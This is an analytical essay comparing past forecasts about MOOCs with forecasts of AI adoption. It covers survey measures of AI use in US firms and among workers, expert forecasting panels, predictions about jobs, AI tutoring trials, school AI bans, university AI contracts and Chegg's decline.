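The eight cases make the list of features look better than it is. Both innovations from outside education changed their industries, but only one from education did. Knowing only whether an innovation came from education is therefore enough to classify all but one of the cases correctly, which is about as well as any feature on the list does alone.

King and Baatartogtokh's cases are a partial check on the consent rule, because they include innovations from other industries that incumbents absorbed or outlived. Credit scoring helped the banks that lent to businesses, and the banks themselves decided to use it. Disney worked with the computer animation studio Pixar and later bought it. Online law schools have not displaced ordinary ones, and the American Bar Association limits how much accredited schools may teach online. The first two cases fit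 the rule. Law schools fit only if the scorer realises that students are paying for the right to sit the bar exam. A scorer who thought they were paying for lectures would have forecast that online schools would displace ordinary ones, and many people made the same mistake about universities in 2012.

The rule "either it needs no licence that incumbents control, or it improved fast" also sorts the eight cases perfectly. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there are many possible rules. Five features yield 25 simple ones: five that use a single feature, ten that require both features in a pair, and ten that require at least one of the pair. Scoring "partly" as yes in one version of each rule and as no in another doubles the total to 50. Eight cases can turn out in 2^8, or 256, ways, so if the outcomes had been random, the chance that at least one rule fitted perfectly would have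 been as high as one in five. The freedom to choose the cases, features and scores raises that chance further.

Some features are safer to rely on because a forecaster can judge them early. Anyone in 2012 could have established who had to consent to a MOOC carrying credit, who awarded degrees and what students were paying for. The first figures on effort arrived that July. Improvement is much harder to predict, even for experts. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned disk-drive makers in 1995 that new 1.8-inch drives threatened companies that stuck with the 2.5-inch size, but the larger drives won and the smaller ones disappeared. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, which then improved faster than ultrasound did. A forecaster should therefore rely mostly on consent, licences and payment, and treat predictions about improvement as uncertain.

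In 1983 Rogers described the remedy, which is to measure an innovation's attributes at one time and its spread at a later time, as a 1974 study did by collecting consumers' ratings of new products before they went on sale. Researchers could test absorption the same way. They could take every new product that the trade press called revolutionary in, say, 1995, have people score each one using only what was in print that year, and then look up what happened. If consent and payment still identified the transformative ones among a hundred products, most of them long forgotten, the rule would deserve much more trust than eight famous cases can give it.

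## How have forecasts of AI adoption fared so far?

American firms' forecasts of their own AI use were too high at first, close by the end of 2025 and too low by the autumn of 2026. Commentators who thought adoption was stalling in 2025 were proved wrong within a year. Most of the famous predictions about jobs are for 2030 or have no date.

### What counts as using AI

Depending on the definition, 18, 32, 41, 54 or 78 per cent of America was using AI at the end of 2025.

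| Share | What it counts | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | December 2025 |
| 32% | Workers whose employer is such a firm | The same survey | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | November 2025 |
| 54% | Workers whose employer uses language models | Senior executives | November 2025 |
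| 78% | Workers whose employer uses any AI | Senior executives | November 2025 |

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code, and chatbots run on one kind of it, called language models. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three surveys behind these figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculates the 32 per cent from answers to the Census Bureau's survey.

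Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count firms, workers whose employers use AI, or workers who use it themselves. Imagine a town with 99 shops of 5 workers each and one company of 505, where only the company uses AI and 200 of its staff use it. Then 1 per cent of firms use AI, about half of workers have an employer that does, and 20 per cent of workers use it themselves. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and employ about 27 per cent of workers, while the 0.9 per cent with 250 or more employ 56 per cent.

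Allen thinks these differences in firm size probably explain much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 per cent and the executives' 78 per cent. They cannot explain all of it, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18 per cent only to 32. That leaves a gap of 46 points even though both figures then measure the share of workers at firms that use AI. Allen offers several other reasons. Census respondents may think the question is about substantial use, and about one in ten say they don't know. Executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

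Surveys of workers also give different figures. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI at work weekly in the second quarter of 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives a figure of 28 per cent of employees, from a two-year study by Gallup and partners published in October. A forecast of weekly use at work could therefore be right by one survey and wrong by the other.

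### A question that changed twice

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It first asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude minor uses such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by this measure rose from 3.7 per cent to about 10 per cent by late 2025. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a firm had used AI "in any of its business functions", and the next figure was 17.3 per cent.

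The size of the jump varied by industry. Allen reports an increase of 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, which works out to a rise from about 5 to 12 per cent, and 10.6 points in professional services, from about 23 to 33 per cent. A factory that used a chatbot for its marketing but no AI on the production line could honestly change its answer from no to yes.

About 7 points of the rise from 10 per cent in 2025 to 25 per cent in November 2026 therefore come from rewording the question, not from growth. Growth under the second wording alone was smaller but still fast. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows use rising from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in under eleven months.

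The wording of the survey question also decided whether a forecast came true. In June 2025 the bank UBS wrote that adoption was "likely to soon cross the 10% threshold", according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. A survey a few months later put it at 9.7 per cent. The new question immediately put the figure far above 10 per cent, so it hardly matters now whether it ever reached 10 under the old one.

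The Census Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first two readings after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, compared with 24.6 just before it. Earlier readings had moved by more than a point in a fortnight without any rewording, so there is no sign yet that the new name confused many people.

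### The stall of 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 to 12 per cent. In November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had also fallen, by one percentage point to 11 per cent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

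Willison redrew the chart a year later. Under the new question, the adoption rate for these large firms rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. The rate rose for firms of every size over that period, reaching 23.3 per cent among those with one to four employees. Results from the old and new questions cannot be joined into one series, so the dip under the old question may have been real, but it was a poor guide to the following year.

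Part of the problem was that the sample included few large firms. About 20,000 firms answer each survey, and in late 2025 only 2.2 per cent of them, or roughly 440, had 250 or more employees. If those 440 were a simple random sample, a reading of 12 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Apollo averaged six surveys, which reduces this noise, but a two-point change over a few months was still weak evidence that the trend had changed direction.

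### Wide use, few hours

Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52 per cent of adopters, followed by strategy and IT. Workers used AI in 23 per cent of firms, mostly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. In 65 per cent of those firms, they used it for three or fewer tasks. Some workers used AI where the firm as a whole had not adopted it.

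According to Allen, 41 per cent of workers in November 2025 used generative AI for their job, 35 per cent had used it in the past week, and 12 per cent had used it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

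The best single measure of how intensively people use generative AI is the share of all working hours in which they use it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate this share from a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put it at 5.3 per cent in August 2026, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. Respondents thought AI had saved them 2.1 per cent of their working hours.

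Those savings go mostly to a few people. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026. They found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly, while another 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours a week or more. That 9 per cent accounted for over half of all the hours saved, so an average saving of two hours a week can obscure large changes in the work of a small group.

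It is less clear whether use is still deepening. The share of workers using generative AI rose every quarter from early 2025, reaching 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). It then fell to 40.5 per cent in August. The tracker's nine surveys had over 40,000 respondents, so a fall of nearly 5 points is larger than chance alone should produce. The mix of respondents may have changed, or some people may have stopped using generative AI at work.

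Other figures rose over the same months. The Census Bureau's rate of AI use among firms went from 20.6 per cent at the end of May to 23.2 per cent in late August. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. That poll counts private use as well as use at work.

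Consultancies report deeper use of AI than government surveys do. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Agents are software that carries out tasks with little supervision. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The Census Bureau found that about a quarter of all firms had used any kind of AI in the past fortnight, so McKinsey's respondents probably come from companies unusually keen on AI.

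### Did firms predict their own use?

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and their answers are the best-documented forecasts of AI adoption. These forecasts have a date, a measure and a published outcome, which almost none of the MOOC forecasts had.

In July 2026, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared these expectations with what followed. It found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to their forecasts. On average the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use, although accuracy varied greatly by industry (Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*). A 2-point error is proportionally larger when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do.

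TechInformed, citing the paper, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. It also reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025 over 20 per cent expected to be using AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent were. The 2023 figures are hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's own fortnightly readings, which rose from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent between September 2023 and February 2024. The early error is clearer in a forecast from early 2024, which was too high. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* recorded an expected rate of about 6.6 per cent by early autumn that year, while Allen's growth figures imply an actual rate of about 5.7 per cent that September.

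The next table adds two forecasts from the past year. Bonney and colleagues report the first, which is 22 per cent. The second comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, in which the expected rate never exceeded 23 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. The 2026 outcomes are averages of the fortnightly readings.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected six months later | Actual | Expected growth | Actual growth |
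|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 22% | 6% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21.1% | 22% | 17% |
| Early May 2026 | 19.8% | 23% at most | 24.6% | 16% at most | 24% |

In 2024, a forecast of no change in AI adoption would have missed by 0.3 points, while firms' expectations missed by 0.9. By 2026, a no-change forecast would have missed by 3 to 5 points, and firms' expectations were clearly more accurate.

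Highfill and Samuels think the record is consistent with firms learning to judge their own uses for AI, though they want a longer series before confirming it. The table suggests a simpler explanation. Firms expected growth of roughly a fifth every time, while adoption first grew more slowly than that, then at about that rate, then faster. The forecast for the end of 2025 may have been accurate only because adoption happened to grow at the rate firms always expect. The latest miss, which came after the paper, favours this explanation, but three forecasts can't settle the question, and the last outcome comes from the "Super Intelligence" wording.

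### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel forecasts figures that will later be published, so anyone can check its answers.

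Its main adoption question uses the share of work hours assisted by generative AI, which Bick and colleagues estimate. That share was 4.1 per cent in November 2024. The median expert forecast was 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030, while the median public forecast for 2030 was 10 per cent.

The measure reached 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and was 5.3 per cent in August. The next table extends the trend since November 2024 from each reading to each deadline, assuming that the forecasts fall due at the end of the year.

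| Basis | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 8% | 18% |
| Trend to May 2026, same number of points added each year | 8.6% | 13% |
| Trend to May 2026, same percentage growth each year | 9.9% | 23% |
| Trend to August 2026, same number of points added each year | 6.2% | 8% |
| Trend to August 2026, same percentage growth each year | 6.4% | 10% |

The experts' forecasts looked sensible and perhaps cautious in May but too high in August, when the public's forecasts looked right. Anyone scoring the panel today should give little weight to either verdict, because only one quarterly survey separates them.

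The measure also counts only the hours people spend using AI, so an agent that works alone for an afternoon after two minutes of instruction adds two minutes. If firms move from chatbots to agents, AI could do a growing share of the work while the share of assisted hours stays the same. The panel's forecast could then be wrong even if the panel is right about how important AI becomes. The experts were too cautious about mathematics, where AI has passed milestones most of them did not expect by 2030, but that question was about AI's ability rather than its use.

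### Claims about jobs

The bold public claims mostly concern jobs, where the deadlines are looser.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Software will read scans better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the profession |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code, then perhaps nearly all of it | September 2025 and March 2026 | Wrong for the whole economy |
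| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not fulfilled at the early end, otherwise open |
| Elon Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots will replace all jobs | 2030 | Not due, and far off the pace |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | "Whole classes of jobs" will disappear | None | No way to score it |
| Jamie Dimon, 2025 | AI "will eliminate jobs" | None | Almost impossible to lose |
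| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution | None | No way to score it |
| Panel experts, 2025 | White-collar employment will grow by 2%, against a trend of 6.8% | 2030 | Not due |
| Executives in four countries, 2025–26 | AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% | About the end of 2028 | Not due |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years, or possibly ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. His forecast was about reading scans, but his advice also depended on the profession shrinking as soon as software could do its best-known task.

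Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made his prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations. He did not say whose code he meant. The prediction may have come close to true at a few software companies, but it failed for everyone else. In August 2026 only about two in ten organisations in the McKinsey survey were even scaling up coding agents.

His claim about unemployment is the most useful of the set, because it has a number and a range of dates. American unemployment was a little over 4 per cent when he spoke. In a labour force of about 170 million, 10 per cent unemployment means 17 million people out of work, roughly 10 million more than in May 2025. No such rise happened in the first of his five possible years. But the claim will be hard to refute even in 2030, because he said only that this could happen.

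When a social media user wrote that AI and robots would replace every job by 2030, Musk, who runs Tesla, replied, "Your estimates are about right." In 2026, people use generative AI for about 5% of their working hours. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to go from assisting with a small share of work to replacing all of it in four years.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, as examples of the warnings they set out to test. Both warnings are nearly certain to come true in some sense, because almost every technology eliminates some jobs.

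### What employers report so far

Firms have reported little effect of AI on their headcount. Tabarrok compares two rounds of a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment in the past six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 per cent reported no change, 2.8 per cent an increase and 2.6 per cent a decrease. Two years later, after AI use had roughly doubled as measured by the Bureau's original question, the figures were 95.7, 2.3 and 2.0 per cent.

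Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. American executives expected AI to cut employment by 1.2 per cent, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent (NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). At least one of those two forecasts will prove wrong by the end of 2028. Even the cut that American executives expected is far smaller than the rise in unemployment that Amodei described.

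These answers are limited as evidence about jobs because they leave out firms that have closed, such as a customer-service contractor that shut down because its clients bought chatbots. They also don't count young people who were never hired as job losses, and executives expect about two-thirds of their cuts to come from hiring fewer people. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar declines, but they were not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more of their functions tended to lose staff, although only 2 per cent of firms said AI had reduced employment.

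Firms also find AI's effects harder to predict than its use. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–18 with what later happened in their industries. TechInformed reports that industries where firms wanted to automate labour showed no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. Industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services did see faster productivity growth. Adopters were then a small minority of firms, so a real effect inside them could easily have been invisible in industry-wide data.

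### The 2026 survey of economists

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast ability and economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the odds of three scenarios for 2030:

- slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day
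- moderate progress, in which it can do almost all such jobs that take five days
- rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

Respondents then forecast economic growth and employment, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so a respondent could expect both rapid progress and slow adoption.

Economists gave a 47 per cent chance to the moderate scenario and 14 per cent to the rapid one. AI specialists gave the two a combined 62 per cent, almost the same as the economists' 61. Yet the median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year, only somewhat above the 2 per cent that government and private forecasters typically expect. The economists' written reasons, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, included the decades that electricity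 and computers took to raise productivity, work that still depends on people, and shortages of power and chips.

For the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5 per cent a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050, and attributed about half the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Amodei's lower figure implies about as many extra people out of work twenty years earlier. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050 in that scenario.

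Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Published estimates of the economic effects also vary. According to the paper, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity, a different measure, in the countries most exposed to AI. Because these estimates differ over AI's effects, news of a more capable model does little to show which is right.

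All of the survey's forecasts are for 2030 or later. The growth and employment figures will be easy to check, but deciding which scenario came true will take judgment, because AI may match the rapid scenario in programming and the slow one in housework.

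## Does the comparison between MOOCs and AI hold?

The comparison holds for AI in schools and universities, but not for AI that does people's work for them. Students have mostly ignored the AI tutors that schools provide, and institutions still decide who teaches and who earns a degree. But Chegg, which sells homework help, lost half of its main business in a year as students turned to chatbots. By November 2026, the best AI model could complete two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. MOOCs never took business from a company on that scale or did paid work.

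### A tutor for every student

The forecasts about AI tutors were as bold as those about MOOCs. In April 2023 Bill Gates told a conference in San Diego that within 18 months chatbots would be helping children learn to read and write better. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) also quotes him as saying that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could". By October 2024, when the 18 months ended, chatbots had surely helped some children with their writing, but that part of the forecast was so cautious that it was almost certain to come true. There was no good evidence that a chatbot could teach reading as well as a human tutor.

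The historian of education Diane Ravitch (2023), in *Bill Gates Says AI Will Teach Reading Better Than Humans*, combined the two halves, much as others had done with Thrun's forecasts. In her version, within 18 months AI would teach reading and writing better and more cheaply than a person. She doubted this on base-rate grounds, arguing that none of Gates's earlier predictions about education had come true.

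Sal Khan, whose non-profit Khan Academy offers free lessons and exercises online, made the larger claim. In a 2023 talk he said AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal tutor, but he gave no date. He cited a famous and disputed 1984 study, which reported that one-to-one tutoring could lift an average student to about the 98th percentile. OpenAI had given Khan Academy early access to GPT-4, and the organisation used it to build Khanmigo, a chatbot that offers hints and questions instead of answers. Watters (2026) writes in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that Khan had earlier predicted a similar revolution from "personalized learning".

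In theory, an AI tutor would solve the MOOC's old problem of expensive personal help by answering any student's question at any hour. The forecast therefore assumed that students went without help mainly because it was expensive.

By 2026 Khan no longer thought so. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told the education news site Chalkbeat, in an article carried by WSB-TV as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most never do. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, said students are not good at asking questions. One Indiana high school had appeared on national television as an early adopter, but a geometry teacher there had stopped using Khanmigo in class because her students found it frustrating.

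Meyer concluded in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that the idea of software that tutors as well as people had died. Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had not said this, only that the first version did not change learning as much as many had hoped, and that Khan Academy had since built a better one. This was a plainer admission than the founders of MOOC companies made about completion rates, but it covers only one version of one product, so the original forecast stays open indefinitely.

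### What students did with a free tutor

The best evidence on Khanmigo supports Khan's account. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were at least a year behind in mathematics and had an extra remedial period every day. Some used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in that period, while the others continued their usual remedial work, which often involved other software.

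Students with Khan Academy gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than those without it. Over a school year, the difference was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is roughly a thirtieth of the gain in the 1984 study. For students who took part actively all year, the estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations.

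Nearly all the students (96 per cent) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Many students tried to get the answers out of Khanmigo and largely gave up on it when it refused, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026). Counting the students who had ever used the tutor would have made it look like a great success, as registrations did for MOOCs.

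Barshay's claim that the tutor added nothing goes a little beyond what the trial can show. Every student in the Khan Academy group had Khanmigo, so the trial did not compare the exercises with and without it. The claim rests on a comparison with earlier studies, in which Khan Academy alone produced gains of about the same size.

A better reason for doubt is that the trial tested a tutor released in 2023. Khanmigo used to sit in a separate tab, and now it appears automatically when a student gets a problem wrong. Khan also plans to give students credit for redoing a problem with its help. These changes address the problem Oreopoulos and Low identified. But the trials of planning prompts in MOOCs are a reason for caution, since those small nudges worked in a few courses but did little in 247.

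Adults may use a tutor more willingly than twelve-year-olds in a remedial class, and Andrew Ng is betting on that. According to Dina, his company LearnVector plans AI agents that tutor white-collar workers one to one and drill them until they can prove they have mastered a skill. Coursera bought a third of the company for $100 million, which values it at about $300 million. Ng also chairs Coursera, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal. Selling to white-collar workers is sensible, because the MOOC business that lasted was selling job skills to already educated adults. But workers still have to turn up and practise, so the number to watch is how many come back for a second skill.

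### Does AI help people learn?

The Tennessee trial is one of the few strong studies. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection met its standard for testing cause and effect. That is only 3 per cent, but the collection includes many surveys and reviews that were not meant to test causes. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were experiments or similar studies, and 32 of those met the standard.

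Walker and colleagues found that students learned more often when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. One study they describe compared practice on an online mathematics platform using word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the word problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on the word problems in supervised tests, apparently because they had skipped the practice that would have taught them.

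Other studies are more encouraging. American college students who used a chatbot to study unfamiliar material did better on a later test taken without it, though an earlier study of Turkish high-school students had found the opposite. AI feedback on students' work led to about as much learning as teachers' feedback. But where learning gains lasted, researchers had checked only three days to a week later, so nobody yet knows whether the effects of AI tutoring last longer than that. Students often enjoyed working with AI more but did not learn more from it.

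David Deming, one of the economists who track how many working hours involve AI, became more hopeful after reading 75 studies. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. To check whether researchers might be hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies with plans published in advance and found that nine were positive, almost the same proportion. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only 14 studies the true share could easily be anywhere from 40 to 85 per cent.

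Counting positive studies also gives small and large trials equal weight. Averaging their results, as meta-analyses do, would be better in principle, but people have done that badly too. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them reported benefits, and the audit found serious flaws in the work.

Deming and the Stanford team agree that a student who thinks first and then consults AI tends to do better than one who lets AI do the thinking. Learning with AI therefore takes much the same effort as learning from a MOOC. Deming lists Gates and Ng among those who now worry that chatbots harm learning.

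### Bans in schools, contracts in universities

On 2 September 2026 New York City barred students up to the eighth grade from using AI in class, and allowed high schools a limited set of approved tools. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* Later that day Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices, covering all of its roughly 378,000 students. The two districts are the country's largest, but together they teach only about 2 per cent of American public school pupils, and most other districts have not forbidden AI.

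Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recalls that New York and Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT once, in the winter of 2022–23. By May New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. A forecast in January 2023 that big school districts would keep chatbots out would have been wrong within months, while a forecast that August that the bans were over for good would have looked right for three years, until the new moratoriums.

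The new rules may last longer, because parents and teachers campaigned for them. In March, New York proposed leaving most decisions to individual teachers, but dropped the plan after a backlash. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either city tries to relax its rules again.

These bans show that schools have much more control over lessons than over homework. A district can block a website on its own laptops, but many students have a phone. In a 2025 national survey by the research organisation RAND, 54 per cent of middle and high school students said they used AI for school, according to Barnard, Fesler and Loeb in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. No district ever had to ban MOOCs, because students had no reason to take one in secret.

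American universities have been buying AI for everyone instead. California State University signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in January 2025. In a student opinion piece, *A dirty secret in disguise*, DeHoyos (2026) complains that the faculty never consented. The system now has a three-year contract worth $39 million, which students at its San Diego campus protested in October (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

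The University of California (UC) followed on 19 November with a one-year agreement. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) cites the *Los Angeles Times* for the price of $1.2 million. Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, so the price is about $2 a person for the year. California State, a system of similar size, pays about $13 million a year. OpenAI presumably accepts UC's low price because it wants students to get used to its product. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty called the deal "unwise".

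Universities made courses for the MOOC platforms in 2012, but in 2026 they are customers of the AI companies. Their AI contracts look most like purchases of a learning management system. A contract can make half a million people potential users at once, but it doesn't help predict how much any of them will use AI.

### Why did Chegg fall when universities did not?

Chegg sold subscriptions to students who wanted answers and explanations for their homework. EconoTimes reports that its total revenue fell 40 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from Academic Services, the homework business, fell from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from Skilling, which teaches job skills, fell from $17.6 million to $16.4 million. Chegg blamed fewer site visits and subscribers and the spread of free and paid AI services, and its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said AI had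 "hit our business hard".

The evidence points to AI as a cause of Chegg's decline, though a company in trouble has a motive to blame a new technology instead of its own management, and the end of the pandemic is another possible cause. Campuses had been open for years by 2026, and a business that halves in one year is losing customers to something recent. Of Chegg's two businesses, the one that a chatbot could replace collapsed, while the one that still required customers to study shrank only a little.

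Chegg had none of the protection that universities had against MOOCs. Its answers carried no credit and needed no licence, and students could use a chatbot without anyone's permission. Chatbots took even less effort to use than Chegg, replaced exactly what its customers were paying for, and improved quickly. Chegg therefore looks like the newspapers that lost their classified advertising to free websites.

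Universities can give students a degree that employers recognise, and a chatbot cannot. American colleges had about a million more students in autumn 2024 than in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. A student who gets an essay from a chatbot still needs a university to mark it, so AI replaced Chegg as a supplier to students but did not replace the universities that set the work.

That protection depends on marks reflecting what students have learned. In 2023, Wiley predicted in *What the Past Can Teach Us About the Future of AI* that language models would cause "something like an assessment crisis in education". That prediction has held up far better than the forecasts about tutors. Deming describes a course at Brown University where students were not supposed to use AI and averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised final exam, many students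 dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49 per cent.

Universities that can hold supervised exams can protect their marks, at some cost. The risk is probably greater for online degrees, including the master's programmes that grew out of MOOCs, because their students do most of their work at home. If employers stopped trusting grades, AI could weaken the credential that protected universities from MOOCs, even if no rival offered a better one. There is little sign of that so far.

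### Where AI differs from MOOCs

Anyone can start using AI or a MOOC without asking permission. But learners needed a university's consent to turn a MOOC into credit, whereas a chatbot's answer is useful immediately. Workers also use AI in firms that have not adopted it. Consent matters more for agents, which can't do much without access to a company's files, accounts and customers, and only the employer can grant that access.

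The difference in effort is larger. A MOOC took weeks of work, and most people gave up, while asking a chatbot to draft a letter takes a minute. Effort matters a lot even when the technology is the same. The Tennessee students were quick to ask the chatbot for answers but lost interest once using it required work.

AI has also improved at tasks people pay for, whereas MOOC completion rates did not improve. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude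 Opus 5.5.

Nearly three-fifths of the projects still fell short of a professional's work, and clients cannot know in advance which will. Someone therefore has to check every result, which for some projects takes almost as long as doing the job. The index also measures what agents can do, not what clients buy, so it could reach 90 per cent while many clients kept hiring people they knew.

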